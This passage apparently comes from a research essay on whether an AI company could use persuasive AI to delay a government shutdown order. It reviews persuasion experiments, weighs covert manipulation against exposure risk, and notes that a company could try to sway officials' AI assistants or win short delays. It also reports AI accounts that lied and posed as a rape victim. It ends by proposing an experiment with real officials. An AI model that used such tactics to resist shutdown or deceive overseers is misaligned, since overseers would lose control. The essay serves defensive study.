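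People who chose to talk to a company's AI would probably agree with the company already, so the conversation would change their opinions less. It might still lead them to act. If 5.4 million people, or one adult in fifty, had the conversation and petition signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, the company would gain about 1.1 million signatures. Some of these people would have signed anyway, so the real gain could be much smaller. But members of Congress would notice even several hundred thousand signatures, whereas they would never notice a change of 0.08 points in a poll.

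### Why officials may be harder to persuade

Officials can't easily avoid hearing a company's case, but a phone call removes much of the AI's advantage in speed. People speak at about 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, so a good lobbyist can say far more in a call than a debater could in a text conversation. The company could instead send a long memo written by its AI, but the AI couldn't then answer objections. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

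The participants also had little to lose. Changing a survey answer has no consequences for the person answering, and the most anyone could give in the donation experiment was a £1 bonus. A utility worker who refused a lawful order could lose their job, and a cabinet secretary who let a dangerous AI keep running could be blamed for a disaster.

Officials would usually hear the other side too, as they did in June when Amazon and others contacted them about Fable 5. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories, but that a later correction reversed the effect. Officials who kept hearing from both sides would probably be persuaded less than participants who heard only one.

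Officials could also sensibly ask a rival's AI to check the company's claims, but that AI might be persuadable too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested leading models as judges of difficult legal questions and found that some were much easier to sway than others. A company could therefore write its arguments to persuade the official's AI assistant instead of the official.

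Secret persuasion could backfire if anyone discovered it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued for policies in conversations with 1,500 British adults. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points when participants got no warning and by 13.1 when it was labelled as an AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points when participants could also read its instructions to persuade them and hide that goal, and these participants supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

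Warnings don't always work this well. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, told shoppers that a chatbot would promote certain products, and 55.5% still chose one of them. But a shopper has little reason to resist a suggestion that looks good enough, while an official who caught an AI company manipulating the government would have new evidence that its AI was dangerous.

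Suppose an official has a 50% chance of ordering a shutdown. Secret manipulation lowers this to 35% if nobody notices and raises it to 90% if somebody does. The company then gains on average only if:

chance of exposure < (50 − 35) ÷ (90 − 35) ≈ 27%

These figures are invented, but they show why a company might prefer to argue openly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A company that only gave reasons would have much less to fear from exposure.

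### Why the experiments may understate the risk

No superhuman persuader is known to exist, so none has been tested. The 2025 experiments found that ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. If that steady trend held, 100 times as much would add only about 3 points. But the trend comes from short conversations with strangers, and a superhuman AI might spend months learning what a particular official wanted and whom they trusted.

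Ethical rules also limit what researchers can test. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. The AI accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. They lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch still thinks current AI is between the average person and the average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing attention.

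Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has carried over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use AI models. This is good evidence that today's AI can't easily sway a country. It is weaker evidence about individual officials, because a successful secret attempt to influence one might never become public.

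A company wouldn't have to seek an official's attention if the official already used its AI for advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using the military's Maven system could match the performance of a targeting operation that needed more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq War. A smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that people rely too much on automated advice, though the problem varies with the task and with how accountable they are for the result.

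Training may make officials more careful. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as young, university-educated members of the public, though the public sample took the test three years earlier. Cadets who were told that the adviser had been extensively tested changed their answers nearly twice as often as those told that testing was still under way. Cadets are not yet officers, but this second result suggests that whoever certifies a military AI has a lot of influence over how far officers trust it.

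Kalla's experiment is reassuring about hidden arguments that an official meets only now and then, but less so about an official who asks the AI directly whether to shut down a data center. That whole conversation would be about the decision, so the effect might be closer to Kalla's 21 points than to one point. But an official who asked Claude about shutting down Anthropic would see the conflict of interest and could ask ChatGPT as well. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that suspicion of bias weakens an AI's influence.

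A company might need only a short delay, so it may not matter that persuasion fades within months. In the earlier example, the government took 233 days to act and the company needed 243, so an 11-day delay would let the company finish first. An official might allow that much time for another safety test without accepting any of the company's arguments.

Officials can avoid this trap by stopping the company's work before they hear its case. The June order kept Fable 5 offline while Anthropic negotiated, so each day of talks gave the company a reason to settle. But while talks dragged on, a company with superhuman AI would gain most from its internal work, which that order mostly allowed to continue.

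### A more useful experiment

A better experiment would use people who do these jobs, such as grid operators, agency lawyers, bank compliance staff and military officers. They would take part in a realistic exercise over several weeks, ending with an order to shut down an AI company. Researchers would randomly assign them to hear from human lobbyists, from lobbyists helped by AI, or from an AI directly. Some participants in each group would also have a rival AI to advise them. The researchers would record whether and how quickly each person acted, since opinions alone are a poor guide to action.

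The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose 80% of officials act after hearing from human lobbyists and the researchers want to detect a fall to 60% when AI helps. By the usual statistical standards, they would need:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 78

Three groups would need about 235 people, almost exactly the number of cadets in the West Point study. Measuring the benefit of a rival AI adviser would take more people. If AI-assisted lobbyists delayed officials no longer than human lobbyists did, the case that current models allow an escape by persuasion would be much weaker. Researchers could then repeat the exercise with each new generation to see whether the delay grows.
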